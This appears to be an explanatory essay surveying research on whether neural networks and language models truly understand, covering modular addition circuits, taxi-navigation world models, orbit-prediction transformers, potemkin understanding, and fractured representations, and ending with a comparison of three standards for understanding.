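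Averaging fails when two numbers sit opposite each other on the circle. The point halfway between 10 and 4 on a clock is the centre, which has no direction, so that circle gives no answer. With 113 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but the signal is weak when they nearly are, and the network has to rely on circles with other values of *k*. An interpreter can use this to tell the algorithms apart, because a network that averages should be less confident about some pairs than others, while one that adds angles should not.

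If both networks get every sum right, testing their answers can't show which algorithm each one uses. It is hard to see why only one would understand modular addition, since both replace thousands of separate facts with a compact rule. More than one internal organisation can therefore be right for a task, and an interpreter who looks for only one algorithm might wrongly conclude that a network has merely memorised the answers.

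A pocket calculator is a problem for anyone who thinks either network understands. It also uses a compact method to get a whole class of sums right, yet few people would say that it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network discovered its method, whereas engineers designed the calculator's. But if someone copied the network's trained weights into a calculator, the two would work the same way. It seems better to call such a circuit one component of understanding, which also requires a system to connect the rule with other things it knows.

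### Many mechanisms side by side

In larger models, general mechanisms operate alongside cruder ones. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features represents a total of around 92, while others represent a total ending in 5 or in 95, and together they produce 95. Even for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway promotes sports in general and another basketball in particular. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

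The mixture can be harmful when a crude mechanism overrides a good one. Researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can outweigh the circuit. Models are therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations". People make similar mistakes, but Beckmann and Queloz think people have a distinctive ability to override their rules of thumb and look for simpler, more unified explanations. They conclude that models can have real understanding without deserving the trust we would give a person with the same understanding.

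There is some evidence that these mechanisms can be separated. Merullo and colleagues (2025) identified weights that matter for only a few inputs and removed them from a model. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it is given.

Training also fixes a circuit in place, so the circuit's presence doesn't show that the model can find a new rule for an unfamiliar problem. Beckmann and Queloz point to the ARC-AGI tests, in which a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. They wrote that language models typically had more difficulty with these tests than people do. Newer models have since done much better on the first version, and the designers have released harder versions that people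 can still solve. Even a high score wouldn't show whether a model inferred one rule or combined many partial ones.

### Models that navigate without a coherent map

Other researchers have tested whether a model that predicts well has learned the structure behind what it predicts. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) trained transformers to predict the next turn in sequences of directions taken from Manhattan taxi rides. The researchers then reconstructed the street map that each model's answers implied, and it bore little resemblance to Manhattan. Detours also disrupted the models' routes. Keyon Vafa, who led the study, told MIT News that closing 1 per cent of streets reduced accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

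*World Modeling in Transformers* argues that a bad reconstruction doesn't show that the model's own map is bad. A driver with a perfect map can still get lost if he mistakes where he is on it. The accurate map inside TaxiGPT, the version trained on random walks, is strong evidence against the claim that the model had no coherent map. But the model still navigates badly around closed streets, and a passenger would reasonably say that a driver with that problem doesn't understand the city well. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that models trained differently handled detours better, so the weakness seems to depend partly on the training method.

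### Models that predict orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a test of how a model generalises when it learns something new. In their simplest example, a walker moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of five positions, starting at the left end. A transformer trained on sequences of these moves always predicted a legal move. The researchers then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on a few labelled sequences. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at the second position, so a model that generalises according to position should give them the same label.

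On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating such sequences alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Perfect predictions therefore didn't guarantee that a model would use the walker's position when it learned a new task. In Othello, models tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves.

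In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (the maximum is 1). Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses, but Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity that applies to much else. To see whether the model was more like Kepler or Newton, they trained it further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

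The model's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. For a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law. For the transformer, it found a different, meaningless law in each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The researchers conclude that the transformer relied on separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

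Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to how the model received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so at the start of training the model had no information about which intervals were close together. It never learned the distances between them precisely, so it couldn't calculate forces. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it learned to recover from small errors.

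They then varied how many past positions the model could see. In Newtonian mechanics, two are enough. If r₀ and r₁ are a planet's last two positions, Δt is the short time between them and *g* is the acceleration due to the sun's gravity at r₁, the next position is approximately

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + gΔt²

In a model given only two positions, a linear probe recovered the forces almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, and the dimensions of the ellipse less well, at about 0.9. In a model given 100 positions, the figures were roughly reversed, at about 0.9 for the forces and 0.998 for the ellipse. So a transformer can learn something like Newton's approach or something like Kepler's, depending on how many past positions it is given.

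This is good evidence that the original failure wasn't inevitable, but Liu and colleagues rely on probes, which don't show that the model uses the forces. The Keplerian model made more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Someone who judged understanding by predictive accuracy would therefore prefer the model without the better explanation. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would do better in situations unlike its training data.

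### Potemkin understanding

Exams work because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and their own haiku wrong. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) call a set of questions a "keystone" if any person who answers them all correctly must have understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but gets the concept wrong elsewhere. The name comes from the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. If models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, an exam that works for people may not work for models.

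"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly, by classifying examples, writing new ones and editing existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

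The average "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both writing and editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rate so that guessing would score 1, which means the models misclassified about 28 per cent of examples. In another test, models judged whether their own examples fitted the concept. On the same doubled scale, their inconsistency ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.03 for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering.

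In these results, a correct definition was poor evidence of how well the models would use a concept. It is less clear that people don't show the same pattern, since students can memorise a definition without being able to apply it, and many people who can define a sonnet would struggle to write one. Mancoridis and colleagues tried adding classification questions to the keystone, which helped only modestly. But they use only examples to support the claim that people wouldn't make the same mistakes, and a comparison group of people who had given correct definitions would have been better evidence. The models also all date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are little evidence of how models perform in 2026.

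The motley mix is a plausible explanation for potemkins. A model might use one mechanism to define a rhyme scheme and another to choose words for a poem, with little connection between them. Interpreters could test this by finding the state that represents the rhyme scheme when the model defines it, then checking whether the same state affects the model's word choices when it writes a poem.

### Fractured representations

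A network can also give the right outputs while its internal organisation is poor. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull or an apple. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, to teach the other to reproduce the finished picture.

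The networks produced practically identical pictures, but changing their weights had very different effects. In the evolved skull network, changing a single weight could open the mouth and leave the rest a recognisable skull. Changes to the other network mostly distorted the picture in ways that did not correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call its representation fractured, because it splits up information that belongs together, and entangled, because it mixes information that should be independent. They suggest that large models may have the same defect, which could make them worse at generalising and at learning new things.

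For large models this remains a hypothesis. The trained networks were each trained on only one picture, so nothing in their training rewarded them for representing how skulls can vary. The modular addition network was trained on thousands of related sums and learned a compact organisation. The study still shows that perfect output on the training task doesn't guarantee a good internal organisation, even when one exists.

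### What each standard counts as a failure

These disputes involve three standards for understanding: success on new cases, the right internal organisation, and a grasp of reasons. The philosopher Alison Hills explains the third in terms of abilities, which include explaining in one's own words why a claim is true and working out what would follow if the reasons were different.

| Standard | What counts as a failure | Example |
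|---|---|---|
| Success on new cases | Wrong answers when the circumstances change | A taxi model that gets lost when a street closes |
| Right internal organisation | Right answers from memory or from unconnected rules of thumb | Blockhead |
| Grasp of reasons | Right answers without an explanation, or an explanation that the system can't apply | A model that defines a rhyme scheme but can't rhyme |

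A system can meet one standard and fail another. The modular addition network meets the first two standards for sums that wrap round at 113. It fails the third, because it can't explain its answers or work out what would change if the numbers wrapped round at 114. TaxiGPT has an accurate map, so it partly meets the second standard, but it can fail the first. Blockhead meets the first for every conversation in its store and even produces sensible explanations, which is why Block thought we need the second.

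Success on new cases is the easiest standard to test, and it is often enough for someone who will use a model only on cases like those in the test. The internal standard matters more when the cases will differ in unforeseeable ways, since a model that relies on a general mechanism should fail less often than one that relies on many narrow ones. But applying the internal standard requires the interpreter to show that the general mechanism determines the answer and that cruder ones don't override it.

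Grasp of reasons is the most demanding standard, and it is easy to misapply. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The model had actually used a different method, so it was wrong about its own processing. But its explanation correctly shows why the sum is 95. Likewise, an adult who knows 7 × 8 by heart may justify the answer by a method she didn't use. To judge whether the model grasps the reason, an examiner should ask it to apply the explanation to something new, such as a sum in base 8, where 6 and 7 make 15.
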